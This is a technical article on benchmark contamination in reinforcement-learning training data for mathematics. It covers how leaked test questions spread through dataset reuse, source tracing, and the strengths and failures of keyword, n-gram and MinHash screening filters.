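# Benchmark contamination in reinforcement-learning training data: screening by keyword matching and LLM-based filtering

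## What benchmark contamination is and how it enters reinforcement-learning data

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or material that reveals them, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. A model's score estimates how well it will do on similar questions it has not seen. If the model was trained on the test questions, the estimate is too high, and the score doesn't show by how much. Developers therefore search their training data for overlap with benchmarks and remove what matches, a step called decontamination.

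Most research on benchmark contamination has dealt with two stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to continue large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate written answers. Since early 2025, developers have put far more effort into another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts questions with known answers, and an automatic check rewards attempts that reach the correct answer. This training uses large collections of such questions. Hard questions with a single checkable answer come mostly from mathematics contests, textbooks and web forums, where benchmark creators also look for questions.

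### What a leaked training query gives away

A training query is a question stored with a reference answer. In each step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training program draws a batch of queries, and the model writes several answers to each, usually with its reasoning before the final result. A checker, which for mathematics is ordinary software, extracts the final result and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more probable.

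Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a query for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box at the end. The checker compares the boxed number with the stored answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1. It does not check the addition, so an answer with two errors that cancel out would receive the same reward.

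When a test question leaks into reinforcement-learning data, training exposes the model to the question but usually not to a written solution. The model's input never includes the reference answer, so the reward exposes the answer only by indicating which of the model's own attempts matched it.

The contrast with the other stages shows up in what each one optimizes. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, set the objectives side by side. Supervised fine-tuning on a question *q* with a written response *r* of *K* tokens (words or pieces of words) minimizes

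$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}),$$

which means that it makes each token of the response more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. Pretraining does the same for running text, without the division into question and response. A leaked solution at either stage is therefore something the model practises word for word. In abstract form, reinforcement learning instead maximizes

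$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(R(o_i), \pi_\theta)\right],$$

where the *o*ᵢ are answers that the model itself has written, *R* is the reward and π is the model's current way of answering. The written response *r* has dropped out. The reference answer enters only through *R*, as a 1 or a 0.

In RLVR, a model can learn nothing from a leaked query until it answers the query correctly at least once. Lambert notes that training has no difference to learn from when the model solves a query in all of its attempts or in none, and that many developers keep only queries the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A leaked olympiad problem far beyond the model's ability is therefore fairly harmless in RLVR data, though it would not be if it appeared with its solution in fine-tuning data. The questions at risk are those the model can sometimes solve, because RLVR can train it to solve them reliably.

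Fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, while RLVR, by Lambert's account, may make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of queries. Runs on larger sets make far fewer passes. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 128 and eight answers per query. On a dataset of 17,000 queries, that is a little under four passes, or about 30 graded attempts per query, if the batch size counts queries.

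The missing solution text also makes such a leak hard to find after training. The usual detectors look for text that a model finds suspiciously probable. Tao and colleagues tested them by mixing half of the questions from two contest benchmarks into a larger set of RLVR queries, training a model on the mixture, and asking each detector which questions the model had seen. The existing detectors did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues' own method did better. It asks the model for a second, different solution and measures how much it differs from the first, because a model rewarded for one approach to a problem tends to stick to it. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, also attribute the older detectors' failure to training that rewards whole answers instead of using word-by-word probabilities, and they look for traces of leaks in the model's internal layers. Both methods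 are recent, and neither can recover an uncontaminated score. Comparing the queries with the benchmarks before training is a more direct safeguard, but it requires access to the queries. It also does nothing about leaks in the pretraining data, and Kocyigit (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that reinforcement learning on clean data can make those leaks resurface.

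### The benchmarks

A few benchmarks recur in research on RLVR. The sizes given for the text-only ones come from *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), an audit of sixteen open RLVR datasets for mathematics.

- GSM8K: 1,319 test questions, all grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition problems.
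- AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026: 30 problems each, from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- AMC23: 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the contests through which students qualify for the AIME.
- MathVista: mathematical questions about images, among them charts, geometric figures and photographs.
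- MathVerse: problems with diagrams, each in several versions that shift information between the text and the figure.
- MMMU: university-level questions with images, from subjects as far apart as art and engineering.

A leaked question can raise a model's score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. A year's AIME benchmark has 30 questions, so three leaked questions that the model would otherwise have failed add ten percentage points to its score. On GSM8K, three such questions add about a quarter of a point.

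### False removals and misses

Screening can remove a query that is not contaminated, which is a false removal, or keep one that is, which is a miss. For example, if 50 of the 10,000 training queries in a hypothetical dataset are contaminated and a screening rule removes 60, at least 10 of those removals are false.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
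| Not contaminated | 20 (false removals) | 9,930 | 9,950 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removed queries that were contaminated, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of contaminated queries that the rule removed, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A rule that removes everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while a rule that removes only exact copies tends to have high precision but poor recall.

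Because contaminated queries are rare, some of the figures a developer might report are misleading. The rule in the example discards only 0.2% of the harmless queries, which may well be negligible for training. But a third of the queries it removed were harmless, so a developer who reported "60 contaminated queries found" would overstate the contamination by a fifth, even counting the ten contaminated queries the rule missed.

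Recall is much harder to establish than precision. Reviewers can check precision by reading what the rule removed, but to check recall they would have to find the misses among the thousands of queries it kept, each of which might match any test question. Xin's audit covers 1,673,514 training items and 1,949 test questions, which makes about 3.3 billion possible pairs, too many for anyone to read. Xin therefore measures recall only among candidate pairs found by an automatic search that takes little compute, so the figure excludes any leak the search missed.

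### The forms a leak takes

Very few leaked questions are identical to the test question. Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" The answer is 36. The following training queries would all be related to it.

| Form | Invented training query | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same question, letter for letter | 36 |
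| Reformatted copy | The same words, with `\(12\)` for 12, an extra line break and "Put your final answer in a box" at the end | 36 |
| Paraphrase | "Twelve loaves leave a bakery before noon, and the afternoon's sales are double that. Find the day's total." | 36 |
| Translation | "Une boulangère vend 12 pains le matin et deux fois plus l'après-midi. Combien en vend-elle ce jour-là ?" | 36 |
| Multiple-choice question turned into an open one | The test version ends "Is the total (A) 24, (B) 36 or (C) 48?"; the training query ends "What is the total?" | 36 |
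| Larger problem containing the test question | "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 3 euros each. How much money does she take?" | 108 |
| Changed-number variant | "A baker sells 15 loaves in the morning and three times as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" | 60 |

Few would dispute that a query with the same content and answer as a benchmark question is contaminated, even if its wording or language differs, but such a query can be hard to find. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that string-matching rules miss paraphrased and translated test questions.

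A training problem can include a test question as one of its steps. Its final answer is different, but a model has to solve the test question to reach it. Xin's audit reuses an existing screening pipeline in which a language model sorts candidate pairs, and that pipeline has a label for this case and treats it as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) also treats it as contamination. The paper defines a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs from a test question on the surface but shares its logical core, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test question.

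Researchers disagree about whether to remove changed-number variants of benchmark questions. Xin's reviewers gave these variants a separate label, and if a query matched a benchmark only in this way, they counted its removal as a false removal. Other researchers would remove at least some of them.

Some real cases fit more than one row of the table. Huang and colleagues print several pairs that they found in public RLVR datasets. In one, a question from the dataset DeepScaleR and a question from MATH-500 describe the same game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta, have the same answer, −3/8, and differ in little more than spacing and the placement of a formula. Another pair, from the dataset Big-Math and the benchmark IMO-AnswerBench, concerns a game on a row of nine cells. The training version asks for the greatest number of moves that ends with the number 2ⁿ in one cell, and its reference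 answer is a formula in *n*. The test version fixes the final number at 2⁴⁰, adds a genie that doesn't affect the mathematics, and expects 200,293,447, which is the formula's value at *n* = 40. The test question is one instance of the general training problem, although the wording makes the pair look like a changed-number variant. A model that has learned the general problem therefore has little left to do on the test question.

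### How leaks spread through reuse

Test questions get into training data by several routes. Developers scrape public web pages that contain benchmarks, and users type benchmark questions into chatbots whose logs may later become training data, as Lambert points out. In RLVR data, though, the main route seems to be building new datasets from old ones.

Sometimes the builders of a training dataset openly include a benchmark. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) lists MATH, GSM8K, Omni-MATH and HARP among the sources of its RLVR dataset. MATH and GSM8K have separate training portions, so listing them does not show that their test questions were included. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and HARP, a set of problems from American contests, have no training portion and were published as tests. Once their questions are in the training data, a score on either no longer measures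 what it was meant to measure.

Dataset builders have some excuse for including benchmark problems, because benchmarks contain well-chosen problems with verified answers, which are scarce. A builder who does not plan to report a score on Omni-MATH loses nothing by training on it. The problem arises later, when someone else builds on the dataset without knowing or checking what it contains.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) followed this process through the documentation of 83 widely used datasets. Software agents built on language models read each dataset's description, papers and code pages to identify the earlier datasets it drew on, then repeated the search for those. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the longest chains of descent, with an average depth of 2.92 against 1.05 for general-purpose data, because their builders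 keep refining the same few collections. DeepScaleR and Big-Math both include Omni-MATH directly, and the paper reports that they contain 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark, respectively. Omni-MATH is not listed as a source for a later dataset, Caco-1.3M, but 37.95% of the benchmark is in it because it drew on contaminated collections. In all, the paper reports leaks from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. *OpenDataArena* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already traced Big-Math to Omni-MATH and warned that builders choose contaminated datasets as seeds for new ones because they consider them high in quality.

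Benchmarks also overlap with one another, so training on problems from one can contaminate another. Because *HARP* and MATH both draw on American contests, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) searched the two benchmarks for problems that begin with the same 60 characters (or 90% of the problem, if that is shorter). Huang and colleagues traced the Archimedes question in DeepScaleR to Omni-MATH, but the test question it matches is in MATH-500. A developer who trains on DeepScaleR and reports MATH-500 scores would therefore be wrong to believe that only Omni-MATH is compromised.

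A benchmark can be contaminated even if it is released after the training data. IMO-AnswerBench came out in November 2025, months after Big-Math, so Big-Math could not have been screened against it. But IMO-AnswerBench reworks older olympiad problems, some of which were already circulating as training queries, so part of the benchmark was contaminated on release. Contest problems written after the training data are safer. AIME 2026, one of the six benchmarks in Xin's audit, appeared after most of the sixteen datasets were finished.

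Benchmark problems can also remain in training data after a developer has tried to remove them. The Allen Institute for AI ran a decontamination procedure on the training data for its open model Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark in the reinforcement-learning portion. ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, and the developers had reported the model's score on it. That score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak is the likely cause. They may be right, but without a second run on cleaned data, the ordinary effect of training cannot be ruled out. The Olmo team has since corrected the dataset.

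### Tracing the sources: ATLAS

A family tree built from documentation lacks a link whenever a builder leaves out a source. Huang and colleagues instead compared the questions themselves. Their four-stage procedure, ATLAS, tries to trace every training query to where it was first collected, such as a particular contest archive, website or textbook series, which they call its atomic source.

1. *Collection and cleaning.* The authors gathered the commonly used RLVR datasets and the older collections on which these draw. The same question may appear in one dataset with an instruction attached ("Let's think step by step") and in another without. For each dataset they therefore read 30 to 50 samples by hand, worked out its format, and reduced every entry to a bare question and answer.
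2. *Hashing.* A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length code, and identical texts always get identical codes. ATLAS computes a 40-character code for each question and goes through the datasets in order of release. The first appearance of a code marks where the question entered circulation, and each later appearance marks a copy. Looking up a code is far quicker than comparing texts, but one changed character produces an entirely different code.
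3. *Embedding search with human checks.* For questions that hashing left unmatched, ATLAS uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It retrieves the nearest known question, and the authors then judged case by case whether the two were really the same.
4. *Repeated source recovery.* If more than 1% of the questions still had no source, the authors read through the leftovers, guessed from their style which collection might be missing, added it and ran the earlier stages again. They dropped any added collection that produced no useful matches, and stopped when the unmatched share fell below 1%.

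The final record holds 1,450,827 instances. Huang and colleagues traced over 99.7% of them to 20 atomic sources and left 4,074 as unknown. Two sources, one of Chinese school mathematics and one of olympiad problems, account for 44% of the total. The thirteen RLVR datasets in the study are therefore largely different selections from the same pool of questions. Xin's later audit of sixteen datasets is consistent with this, since its 1,673,514 items contain only 1,197,691 distinct question texts. Because of this overlap, one leaked question in a popular source reappears in many datasets. Cleaning the source protects every dataset that later draws on it.

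Huang and colleagues then compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaked instances. Some datasets include Omni-MATH or HARP outright, and many have scattered matches to other benchmarks. Because the total counts instances across datasets, a question that several builders copied may well be counted several times, so dividing the total by 1.45 million would not give an accurate contamination rate.

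The leak count also depends on the similarity threshold. The charted leak rates cover only pairs with a similarity of at least 90%. The authors report substantial further leakage at around 80%, especially among multiple-choice questions converted to open ones. Such conversion was common. The Eurus-2-RL-Data team converted the multiple-choice questions in the large NuminaMath collection for its early RLVR dataset, and many later datasets inherited the results. On this evidence, the count is too low. But a similarity threshold can also catch a harmless question that shares its template with a test question, and, as Xin observes, Huang and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed wrongly. The count is therefore good evidence that leaks are widespread in RLVR data, but weaker evidence of their exact number.

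### What DAPO++ can and cannot measure

Huang and colleagues also used their results to build a cleaned dataset, DAPO++. They removed the leaked items from DAPO-Math-17k, a popular set of about 17,000 queries, and replaced them with questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that few later datasets had used. They had trained a separate copy of the base model on each atomic source, and they labelled a question learnable if the base model failed it and the trained copy solved it. They chose the replacements only from learnable questions that were not multiple-choice.

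Models trained on DAPO++ had the highest average score over seven mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average was 29.6%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO, the next best dataset. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 15.7% for DAPO++ and 15.0% for DAPO.

This comparison cannot show the benefit of decontamination, because Huang and colleagues had already removed leaked items from every rival dataset, including DAPO, by the same standard they used for DAPO++. DAPO++ differed in the hand-picked material that replaced its removed items. Comparing it with the original, uncleaned DAPO would not isolate the benefit either, because DAPO++ both removes leaked questions and adds selected new ones.

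The lead is also small enough to be due to chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, the same 8-billion-parameter model averages 29.6% when trained on the cleaned DAPO set, which is level with DAPO++. Isolating the effect of removal requires training on a dataset with its leaked items and again without them, without replacing them. Huang and colleagues ran that comparison separately, on DAPO and on DeepScaleR.

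## Screening by keywords and shared text

The most common rules for finding leaked queries compare strings. They flag a training query that shares enough text with a test question, regardless of what the two texts mean. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) attributes the popularity of such rules to their simplicity and their ability to handle very large datasets. Reviewers can also easily check a string filter's decisions by reading the shared text.

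With most filters, the developer first chooses the benchmarks, then cleans the training queries and test questions, and finally looks for exact copies and partial overlap.

### Choosing the benchmarks

A filter can only find questions from the benchmarks on its list. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of six open language models, scanned its training data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports scores. This protects its own results, but it also publishes the training data, so any matches with the other benchmarks remain for anyone who reuses it.

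Short lists can leave out benchmarks that the developer reports. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to writing and instruction-following tasks and screened their queries against five benchmarks of those skills. They also evaluated models on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions, none of which was on the list. Writing tasks are unlikely to contain contest problems, so the risk is small, but the screening doesn't show whether the queries included questions from these three benchmarks.

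Developers must also decide which portion of a benchmark to search for. For GSM8K, the K2-Horizon team counted only matches with the test portion, since training on the training portion is legitimate. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed matches with every portion, because its developers grade their models on some training portions to get larger samples. Both choices are sound because each covers the questions used to grade the models.

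### Cleaning the text

The same question can appear with different spacing, capital letters or formula markup, so a filter first converts the texts it compares to a common form. The filter in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an openly licensed pretraining dataset, converts characters to a standard encoding, changes capitals to lower case, splits the text into words and drops common English words such as "the" and "of". It then uses search patterns to remove boilerplate, such as exam instructions and formatting remnants.

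Boilerplate left in the text causes false removals. Two unrelated questions might both end with "Let's think step by step and put your final answer in a box", which at 13 words is long enough to trigger some of the rules below even if the mathematics doesn't overlap. When Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) screened training data for a model at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*, their filter flagged 11,874 candidate matches with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. All of them came from generic testing code in a single task. The developers checked the matches by hand and kept the data.

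*MixtureVitae* adds a safeguard against matches on stock phrasing. Its filter uses only the 13-word sequences that appear in a benchmark's test questions but not in the benchmark's training portion.

Mathematics needs extra cleaning because people can write the same formula in several ways. One half may appear as `\frac{1}{2}`, `\dfrac{1}{2}`, ½ or 1/2, and a filter that does not convert them to one form will treat them as different text. Cleaning can also remove differences that matter. If a filter deletes all punctuation, *x* − 3 and *x* + 3 become identical. Even the standard encoding in *MixtureVitae* turns *x*² into *x*2.

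Some filters are adapted to a particular language. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, describes a filter that first maps alternative spellings of a letter to one form (orthographic folding).

### Exact copies and fixed-length substrings

The simplest rule flags a query if its cleaned text is identical to a test question. Hashing makes this fast, as in the ATLAS procedure.

An invented test question illustrates this rule and the others: "How many crates does a farmer need to pack her apples if each crate holds 15 and she has 240?" The answer is 16. The question has 20 words and, without the question mark, 92 characters. If a training query has "the apples" in place of "her apples", an exact match fails even though the problem and its answer are the same.

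A substring rule instead checks whether two texts share a run of characters of a fixed length. Shuo Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), trace one common version to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where a 50-character overlap counted as contamination. They warn that a small difference between two texts can make such rules miss a leak.

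*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses 50-character stretches to measure how much of a benchmark appears in web-scale text. The program takes the stretch that begins at each word of a test question and calculates the share that occur in the corpus. A question is "clean" if the share is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between.

The farmer question has nine such stretches. If "her" is changed to "the", none of them match, because the unchanged text before and after that word is only 43 and 46 characters long. The question would count as 0% matched, and therefore clean, even though a corpus containing the altered copy reveals the whole problem. If the training query instead keeps "her" but has 300 apples rather than 240, the answer becomes 20. All nine stretches still match, since the last one ends just before the final number, so the question would be labeled 100% matched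 and therefore dirty.

### Runs of consecutive words

Most filters count shared runs of words or tokens, known as n-grams, where *n* is the length of the run. Let *G*(*b*) be the set of runs in a test question *b* and *G*(*q*) the set in a training query *q*. The n-gram coverage is

$$\frac{|G(q)\cap G(b)|}{|G(b)|},$$

the share of the test question's runs that also occur in the query. A filter removes the query if the coverage reaches a threshold.

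A 20-word question has 13 runs of eight words. "Her" is word 10 and belongs to eight of them, those that begin at words 3 to 10. Changing it leaves five of the 13 runs, a coverage of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the query, which is a miss. "240" is word 20 and belongs only to the last run. Changing it leaves 12 of the 13 runs, a coverage of 0.92, so the filter removes the query. That is a false removal for anyone who, like Xin, counts changed-number variants as uncontaminated.

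A small edit disrupts matching more when the runs are longer. The question has eight runs of 13 words, and all of them include word 10, "her". Changing that word leaves no matching runs, while changing the final number leaves seven.

| Training query | Answer | 50-character stretches shared | 8-word runs shared | 13-word runs shared | Decision at 0.5 coverage, 8-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
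| Identical wording | 16 | 9 of 9 | 13 of 13 | 8 of 8 | Removed |
| "her" becomes "the" | 16 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 13 | 0 of 8 | Kept |
| "240" becomes "300" | 20 | 9 of 9 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 8 | Removed |

The filter gets both altered queries wrong because overlap depends on where a text differs, regardless of whether the difference matters. Changing a word in the middle breaks as many as *n* of the shared *n*-word runs, while changing the first or last word breaks only one. In a math problem, changing a single number can change the answer, even though many of the other words could be changed without affecting it.

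Short questions are also easier to miss, because each edit destroys a larger share of their eight-word runs. Many contest problems are only a sentence or two long. In a 100-word question, one edit destroys at most eight of the 93 runs, so the coverage stays above 0.9. Paraphrasing usually changes many words, though, and changing every eighth word leaves no run intact.

Very short items may have fewer words than a match requires. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* that an eight-word rule is impractical for a benchmark of film-review sentences, many of which have fewer than eight words. Dropping common words before matching makes this problem worse. Removing the words on a typical list would leave about ten of the 20 words in the farmer question, so a 13-word rule could never match it.

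### Choosing the length and the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the query with the changed "her", but unrelated contest problems that share a stock opening can score almost that high. Many problems begin "Find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers such that", which has 11 words and therefore four eight-word runs. Two unrelated 20-word problems that share only this opening have a coverage of 4/13, or 0.31. The leaked query scores 0.38, so there is little room for a threshold between them.

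Some filters have no coverage threshold and flag a query if it shares a single run of text with a test question. These filters usually require longer runs. *Tmax* (2026), which trains models by reinforcement learning to work in a command line, flags a task if any 13 consecutive tokens also occur in a benchmark task. Longer runs produce fewer spurious matches, which is the reason given for using them, but they can also miss copies that have been slightly edited. In the farmer question, changing one word can leave no 13-word run in common with the original.

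The best evidence on run length comes from pretraining data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) tests how well runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens identify the test items on which exposure seems to have raised models' scores. For almost every combination of model and benchmark, runs longer than eight tokens missed some of these items. The study did not cover reinforcement-learning queries, which are often short and therefore even less suited to long runs.

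Tu and colleagues mention hybrid filters that add a longest-common-subsequence rule to n-gram matching. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the query with "the" instead of "her", this subsequence contains 19 of the 20 words, so the rule would probably catch the leak. But the subsequence is the same length when only the number changes. The rule tolerates small edits better than n-gram matching does, but it cannot distinguish edits that change the answer from edits that do not.

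### MinHash

Coverage divides by the runs in the test question. Jaccard similarity divides by all the distinct runs in either text:

$$J(q,b)=\frac{|G(q)\cap G(b)|}{|G(q)\cup G(b)|}.$$

Calculating *J* for every pair of texts in a large dataset takes too long, so developers often estimate it with a technique called MinHash. A hash function gives every run a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every run in the two texts' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The texts share the same smallest number if that run appears in both, which happens with probability *J*. The program repeats this with, say, 128 different hash functions and estimates *J* as the share that give both texts the same smallest number. It needs to store and compare only 128 numbers per text, however long the text is.

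For eight-word runs, the Jaccard similarity between the farmer question and the query with "the" is 5/21, or 0.24. For the query with 300 apples it is 12/14, or 0.86. MinHash thus leads to the same two errors as coverage.

MinHash is also a poor choice for finding a short question inside a longer one, a weakness that coverage does not share. Suppose the whole farmer question appears unchanged in a 100-word training query. The coverage is 1, because the query contains all 13 of the question's runs. But the query has 93 runs in total, so the Jaccard similarity is only 13/93, or about 0.14, and the query would pass the screen at any usual threshold.

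MinHash is better suited to deduplication, the removal of near-identical documents within a training dataset. *Jais 3* uses it this way, on short overlapping runs of characters, and acknowledges that paraphrased duplicates remain. To screen for benchmark text, it uses n-gram matching, which misses both paraphrases and translations.

### Names, titles and source labels

Keyword rules look for a few distinctive words instead of long shared passages. They flag too much when used alone. Weng and colleagues decided against a rule based on single shared words because long writing tasks share generic academic expressions.

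The filter used keywords to confirm a match. It removed a training query if its cleaned text was identical to a test question, or if the two shared enough n-grams and a substantive "anchor", such as a quoted title, a named person or organisation, the name of a report or a long piece of reference material. This was meant to remove copies of test items while keeping queries that only set the same type of task.

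The filter removed 27 of 12,999 queries. All 27 came from one collection of writing tasks; 12 matched the benchmark WritingBench and 15 matched Creative Writing v3. Weng and colleagues do not say how many more the n-gram rule would have removed without the anchor, so it is unclear how many false removals the anchor prevented.

An anchor works well for writing tasks. Two requests for an essay about the same named report are probably related, while two requests for "a persuasive essay with an introduction and a conclusion" may not be. An anchor would be much less useful in mathematics. The game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta in DeepScaleR and MATH-500 has distinctive names, but the farmer question and most problems about triangles or integers do not, so a filter that required an anchor would miss leaked copies of them. When a problem does have names, a changed-number variant usually keeps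 them, so the anchor would not stop the filter from wrongly removing the variant.

Developers can also search for keywords in the source labels attached to questions, rather than in the questions themselves. If a dataset records where each question came from, they can drop every row whose source is a benchmark. Big-Math, for example, openly includes Omni-MATH, and this filter would remove the Omni-MATH questions even if their wording had changed, as long as the labels were still there.

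The rule depends on accurate labels, which builders often lose when they combine datasets, as happened with the Omni-MATH problems in Caco-1.3M. A label such as "GSM8K" can also refer to the training portion, which doesn't need removing. Source labels are therefore useful for removing large known leaks with little computation, but the remaining queries still need a text comparison.

### The rules that developers disclose

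Spiesberger and colleagues, whose work on semantic duplicates appears above, surveyed the decontamination methods that developers have disclosed in major model releases.

| Model release | Method disclosed, according to Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 13 |
| GPT-4 | Shared substring |
| Qwen | Runs of 13 |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | Runs of 13 |
| Llama 3 | Exact match |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Runs of 10 |
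| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams of unstated length, and a semantic method without details |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact match, shared substring and runs of 20 |
| Olmo 3 | Runs of 13, with further checks only after a first match |

All the methods compare strings except Gemini 2.5's semantic method, which is undescribed. None of the releases reports using MinHash for decontamination. The stated string lengths range from 10 to 20, and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found that filters began to miss contaminated items at lengths above eight. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several of these procedures on known semantic duplicates of programming tasks, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

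The survey covers only what developers chose to publish, so a company may well do more than it discloses. Newer releases often refer to older ones or leave the subject out. Several reports from 2026 give fuller descriptions, with counts.

| Work | Data screened | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 12,999 reinforcement-learning queries | Exact match, or n-grams plus an anchor | 27 removed |
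| *Tmax* | Command-line tasks for reinforcement learning | Any shared run of 13 tokens | No overlap in its own dataset |
| Chang and colleagues | 9.01 million fine-tuning samples | At least half of about 20 sampled eight-word phrases | 3,529 removed |
| *K2-Horizon* | Pretraining documents | Weighted overlap of at least 0.85, starting from runs of eight tokens | 88,625 removed |

The counts cannot be compared as measures of contamination because the datasets, benchmarks and rules all differ. A low count may also mean that the data was clean or the filter missed the leaks.

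Chang and colleagues' main filter resembles the one in the farmer example. For each benchmark item, it takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases and searches for them in the lowercased text of the whole training conversation. It removes the sample if at least half of any one item's phrases appear. Of the 3,529 samples removed, 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and all of those came from one synthetic dataset. *Tmax* reports no overlap between its own dataset and Terminal-Bench 2.0. A developer's choice of source data can therefore matter more than the general level of contamination in the field.

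Because mathematics and science benchmarks leak most easily, Chang and colleagues screened them more thoroughly. They checked every eight-word phrase instead of a sample and found 26 contaminated pairs, 25 of them involving AIME 2024. An embedding search followed by human review confirmed another 42. Most of the 68 pairs were verbatim or lightly reformatted AIME 2024 problems, so even an exhaustive phrase check had missed leaks that differed little from the original. The team also removed borderline cases, which brought the total removed for these benchmarks to 658 samples. These counts come from fine-tuning data, but the team runs the same pipeline over each set of reinforcement-learning queries.

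### Olmo 3's matching tool

The K2-Horizon team used a modified version of decon, a program that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed for Olmo 3. Decon works in two phases to avoid comparing every run in every document.

1. *Detection.* Decon stores codes for the n-grams in the benchmark questions. It then takes n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks them up. Most documents produce no match and need no further work.
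2. *Cluster expansion.* Around each match, decon checks the neighbouring text thoroughly to find how far the overlap extends, and calculates a contamination score.

Sampling at intervals can miss an edited question. Suppose the program takes an eight-word run starting at every eighth word of a document. Any unbroken copy of at least 15 words will contain a whole sampled run. But changing "her" to "the" in the farmer question leaves unchanged stretches of only nine and ten words. A sampled run fits inside one of them for only five of the eight possible positions of the question relative to the sampling points.

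Shorter runs reduce this risk. The example configuration in Ai2's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for the program's Python version, uses runs of five tokens and a score threshold of 0.8. Such short runs produce many accidental matches, but the scoring phase can discard them. Spiesberger and colleagues list a run length of 13 for Olmo 3, so the Olmo team may not have used the example settings.

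The K2-Horizon team chose runs of eight tokens for questions, so that a match needs a longer overlap. Its version gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items than for long ones. It also splits each benchmark item into the question, the answer and any accompanying passage. A document that contains only the question scores lower than one that also contains the answer. This makes sense for pretraining, but a leak in reinforcement-learning data usually contains only the question, so a filter for such data should give the question full weight.

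Most of what the team removed was close to a verbatim copy. Of 197,149 matches, about 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher. Two general-knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of all matches. There were 1,619 matches with MATH-500 and none with AIME 2025. The lack of AIME 2025 matches is weak evidence that its problems were not in the data, because the team acknowledges that its scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, and about 10 trillion tokens of the collection are synthetic, including rewritten mathematics.

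Translation can make English benchmark questions unrecognisable to n-gram matching, so *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) tested its machine-translated data by applying the method to the English source documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran a 13-gram check in each language because its training data included both translated questions and their English originals. The English check found no matches.

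### String matching as a first step

Some developers now combine string rules with methods that compare meaning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes an exact-match check and a search for eight-word runs, followed by an embedding comparison and a language-model check. The string rules catch copied text, so the later methods, which take more compute, are needed only for reworded text.

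*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared each training sample with every question from 30 benchmarks. Two automatic similarity measures produced a shortlist of pairs, and a language-model judge then checked each pair. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data used after pretraining, and 5,878 of these were reinforcement-learning samples. The removed samples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of those checked.

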